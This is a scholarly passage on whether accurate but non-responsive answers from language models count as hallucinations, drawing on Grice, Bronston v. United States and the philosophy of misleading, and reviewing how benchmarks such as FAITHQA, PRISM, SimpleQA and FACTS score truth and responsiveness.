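Grice also distinguishes several ways of failing to fulfil a maxim. A speaker who breaks one quietly is liable to mislead. A speaker can instead opt out openly, for example by saying "my lips are sealed". Two maxims can also clash, as when a speaker can't give enough information without going beyond the evidence. If the report had attributed the fall only to "events in the quarter", answer E would have been as specific as the evidence allowed. But the report names the fire, so E could have been more specific.

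An abstention is more open than answer D, but it can still imply something false. A user who supplies the report and gets "I don't know" may conclude that the report doesn't give the cause.

Grice's theory is about speakers with purposes, and it is debatable whether a language model has any. Either way, users interpret a model's replies with the habits of ordinary conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature lists misleading without lying among the uses of implicature. Whether the definition of hallucination should include answers with false implicatures is a separate dispute.

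### Bronston v. United States

In 1973, the US Supreme Court decided whether a true but unresponsive answer could be a crime. Samuel Bronston, the president and sole owner of a film company that had bank accounts in several countries, had testified under oath in 1966 at a hearing about the company's bankruptcy. A lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

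This was true, but Bronston had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had written cheques on it for more than $180,000. If the lawyer's second question was about personal accounts, it could be answered yes or no, and the reply about the company ruled out neither. A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction in *Bronston v. United States*. The federal perjury law applies to a witness who wilfully "states" something he does not believe to be true. Writing for the Court, Chief Justice Burger accepted that Bronston's answer implied he had never had a personal account, but held that the law did not cover implications, even if Bronston had meant to mislead the lawyer.

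In a footnote, Burger suggests how the implication might arise, much as Grice would. Competent witnesses don't usually answer with irrelevant facts, so a questioner who asks about Bronston's own account and hears about the company's will look for a connection. An unspoken denial that Bronston had an account himself would provide one.

Burger made the questioner responsible for dealing with unresponsive answers. A lawyer who noticed that the answer did not fit the question could have exposed the problem with one more question. Honest witnesses also give unresponsive answers under pressure, because they misunderstand a question or read too much into it. If juries could convict them by guessing at their intentions, people might become afraid to testify. *Perjury Cases*, part of a U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, likewise explains that the jury considers whether the witness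 believed the answer, not whether the witness meant to mislead.

The opinion treats the truth of an answer as partly dependent on the question. The trial judge had given the example of someone who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. Burger doubted that this was even "technically true", because an answer's truth must be judged "with reference to the question it purports to answer". The reply "five" is responsive, so the questioner has no hint that anything is wrong. A witness may therefore commit perjury by understating a number, but not by changing the subject.

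The reasons for the ruling apply only partly to language models. A user can ask a follow-up question, usually with almost no effort. But the ruling relies on a trained lawyer listening for evasions, and many users will not notice that a fluent reply has missed the question. Burger also contrasts testimony with fraud, where the law does punish people who create false impressions with true statements, because they choose and arrange what the victim hears. In court, the lawyers and the judge largely control what information comes out. A model's reply to a question about a report is more like the fraud case in this respect, since the user has little control over which facts it includes.

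### Lying and misleading

On the usual philosophical account, people lie when they assert something they believe is false. They merely mislead when they use a true assertion to suggest something they believe is false.

Stokke argues in *Lying and Misleading in Discourse* that whether a statement is a lie or merely misleading depends on the question it answers. In Stokke's example, Doris got drunk at an office party and insulted her boss, Sean, who took it lightly. She later lost her job in general cutbacks. Her resentful ex-husband tells a possible new employer, "She insulted Sean at a party." If the employer had asked how Doris gets on with Sean, Stokke considers the reply misleading but not a lie. If the employer had asked why Doris lost her job, Stokke considers it a lie, because it directly gives a false reason.

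Stokke supports this with what William could say next. After the question about Sean, William could add that the two are still friends, which would be annoying but make sense. But he could not sensibly add, after the question about the job, that the insult wasn't the reason.

The reply about the July strike resembles William's reply about the job. On Stokke's account, it asserts that the strike caused the fall in revenue, so it is responsive but false. If we take only its literal content, it is accurate but non-responsive. Answer A also leaves out the word "because", so an evaluator who reads A as giving a cause should read the strike reply that way too. There are alternatives to Stokke's account, and van Elswyk's *Deceiving without answering* raises two objections to it.

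Philosophers also disagree about whether misleading is less bad than lying. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, argues that there is always one extra reason not to lie. Language works because people generally follow a convention of truthfulness, and liars benefit from that convention without doing their share to maintain it. In Berstler's example, Judith tells her brother that his disgusting cake is the best dessert she has had all week, when the only other one was burnt. She deceives him but keeps to the convention, because her words are true. Berstler accepts that misleading is usually wrong, and claims only that it lacks this unfairness. Webber (2023) also holds that lies are generally worse, and considers this attitude part of being an honest person.

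Saul takes the opposite view in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), arguing that, other things being equal, misleading someone is no better than lying to them, except in certain very special contexts. In a book published the same year, Saul suggests that we think otherwise because the choice between lying and misleading seems to reveal something about a person's character, and we let this affect our judgement of the act.

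Berstler's argument concerns what speakers owe each other, and it does not show that a listener who is misled is any better off than one who is lied to. A user who reads only that workers went on strike in July may form the same false belief as one who reads that the strike caused the fall in revenue. Checking the statement against the report can reveal the second user's error but not the first's, because the strike did happen.

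## Definitions that count accurate non-answers as hallucinations

Answers D and E contain no false or unsupported claims when checked against the company report. Some researchers would still call them hallucinations, because their definitions also compare an output with the user's request, and neither answer gives the cause the user asked for.

### Departures from the request

In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) count content as a hallucination if it "diverges from the user input", contradicts the model's earlier text, or conflicts with established knowledge. They call the first kind an "input-conflicting" hallucination, according to *HAD*.

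How much this definition covers depends on what counts as input. In the company example, the user supplied a report and a question. Answer D agrees with the report but doesn't address the question, so it is a hallucination by Zhang and colleagues' wording if "input" includes the question. *HAD* matches "input-conflicting" with its own category for contradicting the supplied content, a narrower reading that excludes D.

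Huang and colleagues' survey has a category that is more clearly about the request, called "instruction inconsistency". *HAD* expands their classification and uses this name for two of its 11 types of hallucination:

- Task type inconsistency means that the output carries out a different kind of task from the one in the instruction.
- Task requirement inconsistency means that the output does the right kind of task but misses a specific requirement, such as the format, length, subject or tone.

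A third type, information omission, covers outputs that leave out necessary details from the input. *HAD* groups all three under "faithfulness", which here includes following instructions as well as agreeing with a source.

In one of its examples, a user asks for the sum of a list of five numbers. The output is a note that 32.8 appears twice, followed by the list without the duplicate. The new list is correct, but the output doesn't include the sum. In another, a user asks for corrections to the sentence "The dog barked loudley at it's foe", and the output is "The dog barked loudly." This is grammatically correct but leaves out the foe.

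An output counts as task requirement inconsistency only if it misses a requirement but otherwise agrees with the input and with general knowledge. Answer D fits this type because it addresses the wrong subject, though an annotator could also call it an omission because it leaves out the fire. Answer E fits omission better.

Missed requirements are hard to detect, even for a model trained to find them. *HAD*'s main detector correctly labelled 44% of the task requirement inconsistencies in its test set, and only about half of the outputs it gave this label were real cases. It found 86% of structural faults such as repetition, although it had trained on a similar number of examples of each type. This may be partly because people can disagree about whether an output meets a requirement. Another example in the paper asks for a "high level semantic category" for the statement that stock markets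 are surging. *HAD* counts the output, "Market Trends/Stock Market Performance", as a hallucination, presumably because it is too specific, but many readers would accept it.

Alansari and Luqman use a simpler rule for their Arabic benchmark. Annotators label an answer a "faithfulness hallucination" if it misinterprets the question, whether or not its claims are true. This rule fits poorly with their general definition of a hallucination as an unsupported real-world fact. An annotator who thought that D had mistaken "why" for "how much" would label it a hallucination, but E doesn't misread the question, so it probably wouldn't get the label.

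Misreadings were rare among the stronger models. The rates ranged from 0.73% for GPT-5 and Qwen3 235B (six of 827 answers each) to 13.30% for Noon (110 answers). The questions averaged fewer than 11 words, so there was little to misread. Qwen3 235B rarely misread a question but had a factual hallucination rate of 59.49%, a difference that a single rate for both failures would hide.

### One unmet requirement is enough

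Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalize the same idea in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*. For each query *q*, they imagine a set *F*(*q*) of all correct or acceptable responses, and they count any response outside that set as a hallucination.

They then give conditions for particular kinds of hallucination. Let *I*(*q*) be the set of instructions in the query, including implicit ones. A response *r* is a "faithfulness hallucination" if

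there is at least one *i* in *I*(*q*) that *r* does not satisfy.

Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when Joe Biden took office as president and which opponent he defeated. One reply is "Biden assumed the office of U.S. President on January 20, 2021." This is true, and it would be a partial answer on the partition account of questions, but they call it a hallucination because it doesn't name the opponent.

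Another reply says that Biden secured the Democratic nomination in 2019, which meets neither requirement. They describe the reply with the correct inauguration date as a hallucination "to a lesser degree", but their rule has no degrees. (The reply about the nomination is a poor example of an accurate non-answer anyway, because Biden became the nominee in 2020.)

The formal rule is also broader than the definition in the paper's introduction, which describes hallucinations as plausible responses that are "factually inaccurate or contextually disconnected". The reply about Biden's inauguration counts as a hallucination under the rule, even though it is accurate and connected to the context.

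A second version of the rule divides the query into requirements and the response into propositions. A requirement is unmet if no single proposition satisfies it. This works for the question about Biden but not for a request for an answer of at most 50 words, because length is a property of the whole response. The original version handles that request, so the two versions are not equivalent.

Liu and colleagues' definition requires a false claim. Li and colleagues instead test whether a response belongs to a set of acceptable responses. *Hallucination is Inevitable* uses a similar test, except that its function *f* allows only one correct output for each input. Truth matters in these tests only because false responses are normally unacceptable. A true response can also be unacceptable, for example because it is off topic, incomplete or in the wrong language.

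An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance which answers are acceptable. That is easy for a question about a date but difficult for one about why revenue fell, which people could answer correctly in thousands of ways. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their basic definition compares only the form of responses, so a correct answer would count as a hallucination if nobody had put its wording in the set of acceptable answers. They leave recognising equivalent meanings to other methods.

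The evaluator also has to decide how to treat abstentions. "I don't know" doesn't explain the fall in revenue as instructed, so answer F is a hallucination unless *F*(*q*) includes it. It seems sensible to include abstentions only when the model has no way of finding the answer, but answer F would still be a hallucination under that rule because the user supplied the report.

This rule penalizes models for detailed questions, just as Liu and colleagues' rule penalizes them for long answers. If a model had an independent 5% chance of missing each requirement, it would hallucinate on 5% of questions with one requirement and about 40% of questions with ten. A user who gave more careful instructions would see a higher hallucination rate from the same model.

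### Intent hallucination

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses the term "intent hallucination" for when a response fails to address part of the user's request, "regardless of whether it is factually accurate". The two forms are omission, where the model ignores part of the request, and misinterpretation, where it responds to something the user didn't say or provide.

Their formal definition begins with *C*(*q*), the set of constraints in a query. Each constraint is a short statement of one thing the response must do. An ideal model would respond to exactly these constraints. A real model may behave as if it had a different set, *Ĉ*(*q*), with one constraint missing or replaced by another. The intent hallucination is the difference between its response and the ideal one. In answer D, the model seems to have replaced "give the cause of the fall" with "give the size of the fall".

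Nobody can observe which constraints a model actually used, so Hao and colleagues measure intent hallucination from the output, using a "constraint score". A judge model first divides the query into constraints and sorts them into three groups: mandatory (location, time, subject and action), important (quantities and qualifiers) and optional (everything else). The judge then decides whether the response satisfies each constraint.

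If a query has *M* mandatory, *I* important and *O* optional constraints, and the response satisfies *m*, *i* and *o* of them, the score is

10 × (3*m* + 2*i* + *o*) / (3*M* + 2*I* + *O*).

Suppose the judge finds three mandatory constraints in the question about the company: the answer must be about revenue, concern the third quarter, and explain the fall. Answer D satisfies two, so it scores 10 × 6/9, or about 6.7. Hao and colleagues treat a score of 7 or below as a sign of major intent hallucination, so their method flags D. Answer F satisfies none and scores 0, lower than D, even though it is more open about failing to answer.

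The weights cause a more serious problem when a user rules something out. Suppose the user asks, "Apart from the fire, why did revenue fall in the third quarter?" and the model gives answer A, which attributes the fall to the fire. Hao and colleagues list exclusions among the optional constraints, so "apart from the fire" has a weight of only 1. Answer A satisfies the three mandatory constraints and misses the exclusion, so it scores 10 × 9/10, or 9. Under their guidelines, a 9 means strong adherence to the key constraints, but the answer is useless to this user. A judge might treat the exclusion as a qualifier with a weight of 2, but the score would still be above 8.

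Human annotators graded 1,000 responses to validate the score. The automatic constraint score was much closer to their grades (mean squared error 0.50) than a judge model's simple rating from 1 to 10 (4.72). However, the annotators had been instructed to calculate a constraint score themselves. The result therefore shows that a model can apply this scoring method much as people do, but it doesn't show that people would choose the method if they could judge the answers freely.

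### What the benchmark measured

Hao and colleagues built FAITHQA, a benchmark of 20,068 queries. To test omission, it has 3,000 factual questions with several conditions and 2,000 requests for stories and poems. The other 15,068 queries test misinterpretation by referring to several pieces of text, such as three articles to compare, when one is missing. A good response would point this out and ask for the text or decline to continue.

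The tests covered seven models from 2024 and, to save money, used only 150 questions from each category and difficulty level. All seven models are now obsolete, so the rates are of historical interest. An answer counted as perfect if it satisfied every constraint. GPT-4o answered 49% of the factual questions perfectly, and Llama 3 70B, the best model on these questions, answered 57% perfectly. On the queries with missing text, the rate of perfect responses ranged from 4% to 29%, depending on the model and task.

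For the factual questions, Hao and colleagues also checked how many of the imperfect answers were factually accurate. These are GPT-4o's results, with a last column calculated from the other two:

| Questions | Perfect answers | Accurate, out of imperfect answers | Accurate but imperfect, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture, easy | 51% | 54.9% | 27% |
| Culture, hard | 36% | 36.1% | 23% |
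| History, easy | 70% | 30.0% | 9% |
| History, hard | 43% | 39.5% | 23% |
| Technology, easy | 42% | 63.5% | 37% |
| Technology, hard | 53% | 56.6% | 27% |

If these figures are right, a fact-checker would have found no factual errors in 9% to 37% of the GPT-4o answers that failed to do what the user asked. For Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, 83.8% to 97.6% of the imperfect answers were accurate.

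Oddly, a small model's hallucinated responses are accurate much more often than GPT-4o's, and the paper is inconsistent about what it measured. The results caption defines the figure as the percentage of hallucinated responses that are factually accurate. The discussion notes that larger models have lower figures, and concludes that they make fewer factual errors and that fact-checking catches fewer of their failures. But under the caption's definition, a lower figure means that a larger share of a model's hallucinated responses contain factual errors, so fact-checking should catch a larger share of them.

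The discussion would make sense if the figures were the percentage of imperfect answers that were *in*accurate. The accurate share would then be 36.5% to 70.0% for GPT-4o and only 2.4% to 16.2% for Llama 3 8B. This reading is more plausible, because a small model would probably get more facts wrong, but it contradicts the caption and the paper's description of its method. On either reading, at least 30% of GPT-4o's imperfect answers in every category were accurate. But the comparison between large and small models depends on which reading is correct.

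The fact check also mixes omissions with factual errors, although it was supposed to separate them. The judge looked for both false statements and missing information that the query required, so an answer that omitted something could fail the check without containing anything false.

Hao and colleagues also conclude that perfect answers consistently become rarer as the number of constraints grows. They usually did, but the rate rose in five of the 21 comparisons between easy and hard factual questions. Three of the rises were large: Llama 3 70B went from 48% to 66% on culture and from 52% to 63% on history, and GPT-4o went from 42% to 53% on technology. The declines are also hard to interpret, because the harder questions had more constraints but were also about less familiar subjects, so a model may have failed because it knew less. Hao and colleagues cite the poor results on queries with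 missing text as further support, but those queries are a different kind of task.

### Accurate answers and invented articles

Some of the study's examples are not clearly accurate. In one, a user asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o's list begins with Ferdinand Magellan, described as originally from Portugal but sailing under the Spanish flag.

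What it says about Magellan's origins is true. But the user asked for explorers who met certain conditions, so putting Magellan on the list implies that he met them. If we write the claim out with its context, as Claimify does, it becomes "Magellan [was a European explorer not born in England or Portugal]", which is false. Liu and colleagues' rule could then count the answer as a hallucination without any special category for intent. (Magellan was also killed in the Philippines before the voyage ended, so he is a doubtful choice even without the condition about his birthplace.)

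The answer at least includes the fact that disqualifies him. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o often gave a wrong answer along with the fact that ruled it out, especially when the wrong answer was famous. When asked for festivals celebrated only in England, it suggested Midsummer, "despite being widely celebrated in Scandinavia and Baltic States". A careful reader would notice the problem, but someone who copied only the names would miss it.

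The misinterpretation examples are further from an accurate non-answer. When a user asks for a summary of an article but doesn't attach one, the model may invent an article and summarise it. Hao and colleagues describe one such summary as factually accurate, and its statements about the world may well be true. But the model presents it as a summary of an article it never received. This is fabrication, which most other definitions count as a hallucination.

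GPT-4o invented an article in 81% to 95% of its faulty responses, depending on the topic. Queries that ask the model to compare or summarise three articles, one of which is missing, make up 59% of FAITHQA, so much of the benchmark tests whether a model invents missing documents. That is worth testing, but we can learn little about answers like D from a poor score.

A different set of 3,210 queries produced some closer matches. In each, the user asks how well a response answers a question, using an article as evidence, but leaves out the question, the response or the article. When the question was missing, models sometimes judged how well the response summarised the article. That judgement could be accurate, but it was not what the user had asked for.

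### Counting instruction errors separately

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, also classify failures to follow instructions as hallucinations, but they score them separately from other kinds. They argue that most benchmarks mix different kinds of question, so a wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the model lacked a fact, reasoned badly or ignored an instruction. Their benchmark has 9,448 items in 65 tasks and divides hallucinations into four "dimensions":

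- Knowledge errors happen when the model has learned incorrect or outdated information (1,933 items).
- Missing knowledge means that the model never learned the information it needs (2,078 items).
- Reasoning errors happen when the model has the necessary facts but combines them wrongly (2,995 items).
- Instruction-following errors happen when the model has the knowledge and reasoning it needs, but its output breaks an explicit constraint (2,442 items).

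Each task is supposed to test only one dimension. Wu and colleagues tested missing knowledge, for example, with news published after most of the models had finished training and with descriptions of fictional entities. The reasoning tasks supply the necessary facts in the prompt, so a failure should not come from poor memory.

Their "hallucination rate" is 100 minus the model's percentage score. For closed questions, the score is the percentage of correct answers. For open questions, it is a judge model's mark out of five, converted to a percentage, so an answer with four marks has a hallucination rate of 20%. This definition is even broader than Li and colleagues' rule, because it can count a good answer as partly hallucinated.

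About two-thirds of the instruction-following items in *PRISM* test length, language or a required format. The rest include demands such as using certain keywords or avoiding commas. Answer D could pass all the length, language and format checks. If the question about revenue appeared in a reasoning task, a grader would presumably mark D as wrong, which would raise the rate of reasoning errors. *PRISM*'s category for instruction errors therefore would not measure how often a model gives an accurate answer to the wrong question.

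Wu and colleagues tested 24 models, all since superseded. The table gives the hallucination rates for five of them:

| Model | Knowledge errors | Missing knowledge | Reasoning errors | Instruction errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.80% | 6.35% | 19.68% | 15.77% | 13.90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.31% | 12.80% | 17.19% | 10.85% | 14.29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.83% | 5.57% | 24.67% | 15.35% | 15.85% |
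| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.75% | 6.24% | 29.47% | 13.13% | 17.15% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18.87% | 10.13% | 28.04% | 11.97% | 17.25% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average of the 24 models but ranked eleventh on instruction errors, behind Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1, so the average alone would have been a poor guide for someone who needed output in a strict format.

The rankings as a whole support scoring instruction errors separately. The correlation between the models' rankings on knowledge errors and reasoning errors was 0.68, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between knowledge errors and instruction errors was only 0.26. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 24 models, but they suggest that how often a model gets facts wrong is a weak predictor of how often it breaks instructions.

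Wu and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing hallucinations in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They started with a version that saw one worked example in its prompt. Its hallucination rates were 43.15% for knowledge errors, 11.95% for missing knowledge, 35.28% for instruction errors and 94.99% for reasoning errors, which they tested only on mathematics. The table gives the change in percentage points, so a minus sign means fewer hallucinations:

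| Change to the model or prompt | Knowledge errors | Missing knowledge | Instruction errors | Reasoning errors (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | +0.73 | +1.33 | +0.25 | +0.72 |
| Three worked examples | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| Version trained to follow instructions | −4.54 | −0.17 | −1.52 | +0.18 |
| Extra training on reasoning | +23.87 | +17.61 | +26.59 | −5.90 |

Extra training on reasoning made the model slightly better at mathematics and much worse at everything else, including following instructions. Wu and colleagues conclude that methods for reducing hallucinations often improve one dimension while worsening another.

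The evidence for a general trade-off is weak. The reasoning result comes from one small model and one set of mathematics problems, and a broader training set might have done less damage. The version trained to follow instructions lost only 0.18 points in mathematics, a negligible drop. Across the 24 models, the rankings on all four dimensions were positively correlated, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others.

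## Evaluations that score truth and responsiveness separately

Under some definitions, answer D ("Revenue fell by 15%") adds as much to the hallucination rate as an invented finance director does. Other evaluators score each answer separately for truth or faithfulness and for whether it does what the user asked. Answers D and E pass the first test and fail the second, but many evaluators merge the two scores into one, so readers can't see this.

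### Truthful, informative and "not attempted"

TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of popular misconceptions by Lin, Hilton and Evans, was an early evaluation that scored truthfulness and informativeness separately. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it gives relevant information that helps to settle the question. "I have no comment" is truthful but not informative, as is a true answer to a different question, such as D.

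The best model in the original study, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. Its prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, so most of the 37% that were truthful but uninformative were probably abstentions. The two marks alone can't confirm this, because an abstention and answer D receive the same marks.

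SimpleQA, a 2024 test from OpenAI with short factual questions, uses three labels. An answer is "correct" if it contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer, and "not attempted" if it doesn't contradict the reference answer but doesn't fully contain it either. The third label therefore covers more than abstentions. In one example from the grader's instructions, a user asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, and the model replies that it can't answer without searching the web, but that Obama has two children. The grader should choose "not attempted" even though the second part is true. Answer D would get the same label, since a fall of 15% doesn't contradict the fire.

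Cheng and colleagues adapted these labels for FACTS Parametric, their test of answers from memory. They added a fourth label, "unknown", for answers that the grader can't determine to match the reference or not. They call the share of "not attempted" answers the "hedging rate". If their grader keeps SimpleQA's definition, a model could have a high hedging rate without ever expressing doubt, by giving true answers to other questions. This probably happens rarely in their test, though it would matter more for questions that begin with "why". Each question in their test asks for a single name, number or date, so a reply of the right type usually either matches the reference or contradicts it.

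### Working backwards from the answer

Evaluators of retrieval-augmented generation often report faithfulness and answer relevance side by side. Ragas, an open-source toolkit from 2023, scores faithfulness in the usual way, as the share of claims that the source supports. To measure relevance, it has a language model read the answer and write several questions that the answer would fit. It then compares these with the user's question:

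relevance = average similarity between the user's question and the generated questions.

To calculate the similarity, the toolkit turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction.

From answer D, the language model might generate "By how much did revenue fall in the third quarter?" That question shares a subject and most of its words with "Why did revenue fall in the third quarter?", so the similarity could be high even though the two ask for different things. "The company was founded in 1962" would lead to a very different question and score much lower. The measure is therefore better at detecting a change of subject than at detecting that an answer gives a size instead of a cause.

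It is also designed not to measure truth, so "A strike closed the Leeds plant" would score about the same as answer A. Later versions of the toolkit also check whether an answer is evasive and, if so, set its relevance to zero, as they would for answer F.

### Grounded but ineligible

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked judge models whether an answer did what the user wanted. Their benchmark has 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 private. Each contains a document, a request about it, and an instruction to rely only on that document. People wrote the requests, which cover fields such as finance, medicine and law, and avoided tasks that need creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge.

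Every response goes through two judgements:

- It is grounded (their word for faithful) if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim is enough to fail it.
- It is eligible if it adequately addresses the request. An ineligible response counts as inaccurate in the final score, even if it is fully grounded.

Jacovi and colleagues added the second judgement because a model could otherwise earn a high score with short, evasive answers. In one of their examples, a user supplies a company's annual financial report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This is answer E in slightly different words. The response is grounded, but they class it as ineligible because it gives no reasons.

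Their other two examples are vague in the same way. None resembles answer D, which is precise about the wrong thing, but the judges should catch D too, because they are instructed to list what the user asked for, including anything implied, and check the response against each item. Answer F passes the first judgement, because "I don't know" contains no claim that needs support, but it would presumably be ineligible too.

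The category therefore covers more than non-responsiveness. One prompt in the benchmark requires exactly three bullet points in each section, and a response could answer the question well but fail for ignoring that requirement.

Three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) made both judgements, partly because models tend to favour their own output. The table shows the average scores of six of the nine models tested, all long out of date:

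| Model | Grounded | Grounded and eligible | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.0% | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% | 1.0 |
| o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% | 0.4 |

Disqualifying an ungrounded response changes nothing, because it has already failed. The last column therefore gives the share of all responses that were grounded but ineligible, which ranged from 0.4% to 2.9% across the nine models. (The paper describes the reduction as 1% to 5%, which doesn't match its own averages.)

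The top two models swapped places after disqualification, but the gap between them was only 0.2 points before and 0.7 after, and each score has a margin of error of nearly two points. A clearer pattern is that the four models with the highest grounding scores lost at least 2.0 points each, while none of the other five lost more than 1.2. We would expect this if evasive answers help a model stay grounded, but nine models are too few to establish it, especially when four of them are closely related models from one company.

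### How many ineligible answers the judges miss

These small losses could mean that models rarely give evasive answers, or that the judges usually miss them. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges against human labels and reported a macro-F1 score for each. The F1 score for a class, such as "ineligible", is high only if the judge finds most of the answers in that class and is usually right when it assigns that label. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the two classes, so a judge can't score well by ignoring the rarer one.

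With the best prompt for each judge, macro-F1 was between 69.7 and 71.5 for groundedness and between 55.2 and 60.9 for eligibility. Eligibility looks harder to judge, but groundedness was tested on 402 responses and eligibility on a different set of 450, and the choice of test set can change scores a lot. When Cheng and colleagues later tried version 1's grounding prompt on a new set of 320 responses, GPT-4o scored 59.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56.9, down from about 70 for both on the original set.

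The error rates are more revealing, but the paper doesn't specify whether a "positive" in the eligibility test is an eligible answer or an ineligible one. We can work it out. The published rates are consistent only if 150 of the 450 answers were positive. Suppose that positive meant eligible. The three judges would then have wrongly rejected 62.7%, 74.0% and 80.7% of the eligible answers. With error rates that high, all three would have had to reject the same answer at least 17% of the time, and the leaderboard scores would have fallen much further than they did. Positive must therefore mean ineligible, which gives these rates:

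| Judge | Ineligible answers missed | Eligible answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 5.3% |

The same judges did better, but still poorly, on groundedness, for which the paper does define "positive". They missed between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded answers.

The rule for combining the judges' verdicts increases the number of misses. A response is ineligible only if all three judges find a major problem with it, so together they caught at most the 29 of 150 ineligible answers that GPT-4o caught alone, and missed at least 121. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would catch the same answer in only about three of the 150 cases. The actual number is probably between three and 29, because some evasive answers are easy for any judge to detect.

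Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule so that the benchmark would focus on grounding and remove only the worst responses. Requiring unanimity also prevents most false alarms. The rule is reasonable for a leaderboard, but the resulting 0.4% to 2.9% is a poor estimate of how often models fail to answer, and the true share could be several times higher.

The judges were also better at this task when they did not see the document. With the document in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 92% of the ineligible answers, so the benchmark shows judges only the request and the response. Without the document, however, a judge can't tell whether a vague answer is as specific as the document allows.

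Version 2, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in December 2025, keeps the same prompts and both judgements. It replaces the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and revises the prompt for judging groundedness. The paper gives only the final scores, which count ineligible responses as inaccurate. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, but we can't tell how many of the other 31% were ungrounded and how many didn't do what the user asked.

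### Missing facts and contradictions

Another part of the same suite, FACTS Multimodal, does publish both scores. For each of its about 1,500 questions about images, people listed the facts a good answer must include, along with other relevant facts. A judge model then checks each answer for "coverage", which means it includes the essential facts, and "no contradiction", which means nothing in it conflicts with the listed facts, the image or common knowledge. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

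Because Cheng and colleagues report each mark as well as the combined one, we can calculate how often an answer passed one test and failed the other:

| Model | Passed both | No contradiction, but essential facts missing | Essential facts present, but a contradiction | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 11.2% | 22.3% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 6.3% | 32.1% | 35.9% |

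Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-5 was almost twice as likely to leave out essential facts without contradicting anything, while Gemini 3 Pro more often included the facts along with something wrong. Users might prefer Gemini's mistakes if they can check the answer, and GPT-5's otherwise. Of the figures published for the FACTS tests, the second column is the closest to a rate for answers like D and E, although it also includes partial answers and abstentions. It is approximate because the coverage judge agreed only moderately with human graders.

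Neither score can replace the other. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study of image captions, rejects an existing coverage check as a measure of hallucination. The check asks a judge model whether a caption mentions a particular thing in the picture, such as an arch. A "no" means that the caption left out the arch, not that it contains anything false. Long captions mention more things, so a wordy model would seem to hallucinate less.

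In medicine, an omission can be as harmful as a false statement. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians compare notes written by language models with transcripts of the consultations. The clinicians counted hallucinations, meaning statements the transcripts did not support, separately from omissions of relevant information. They found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and found that the notes omitted relevant information from 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

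The two percentages have different denominators, so counts of major errors are easier to compare. The clinicians rated 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 major errors, compared with 84 for hallucinations. A hospital that tracked only the hallucination rate would have missed most of the major errors.

### Legal answers that are accurate, incomplete or hallucinated

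Magesh and colleagues graded every answer by hand in their study of legal research tools, which allowed for finer distinctions than a judge model's yes or no. They put 202 queries to each tool in the spring of 2024 and first marked each response for correctness. It was incorrect if it contained any false statement, however minor, and a refusal if the tool declined to answer. They then marked the correct responses for groundedness, which in their usage requires citations to legal sources that really do support the answer. These marks produce three final labels:

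- An accurate response is correct and grounded.
- A hallucinated response is either incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that doesn't support it.
- An incomplete response is either a refusal or a correct answer without the necessary citations.

The "Refusal" category also includes responses that contain nothing false but don't answer the question. The graders' instructions gave these a separate code, "Irrelevant/Unhelpful". In the instructions' example, a user asks whether police in California have to tell drivers why they are being pulled over, and the response explains when officers need a warrant to enter a home. Magesh and colleagues merged this code with stock refusals before the final analysis, so their results don't show how common such answers were.

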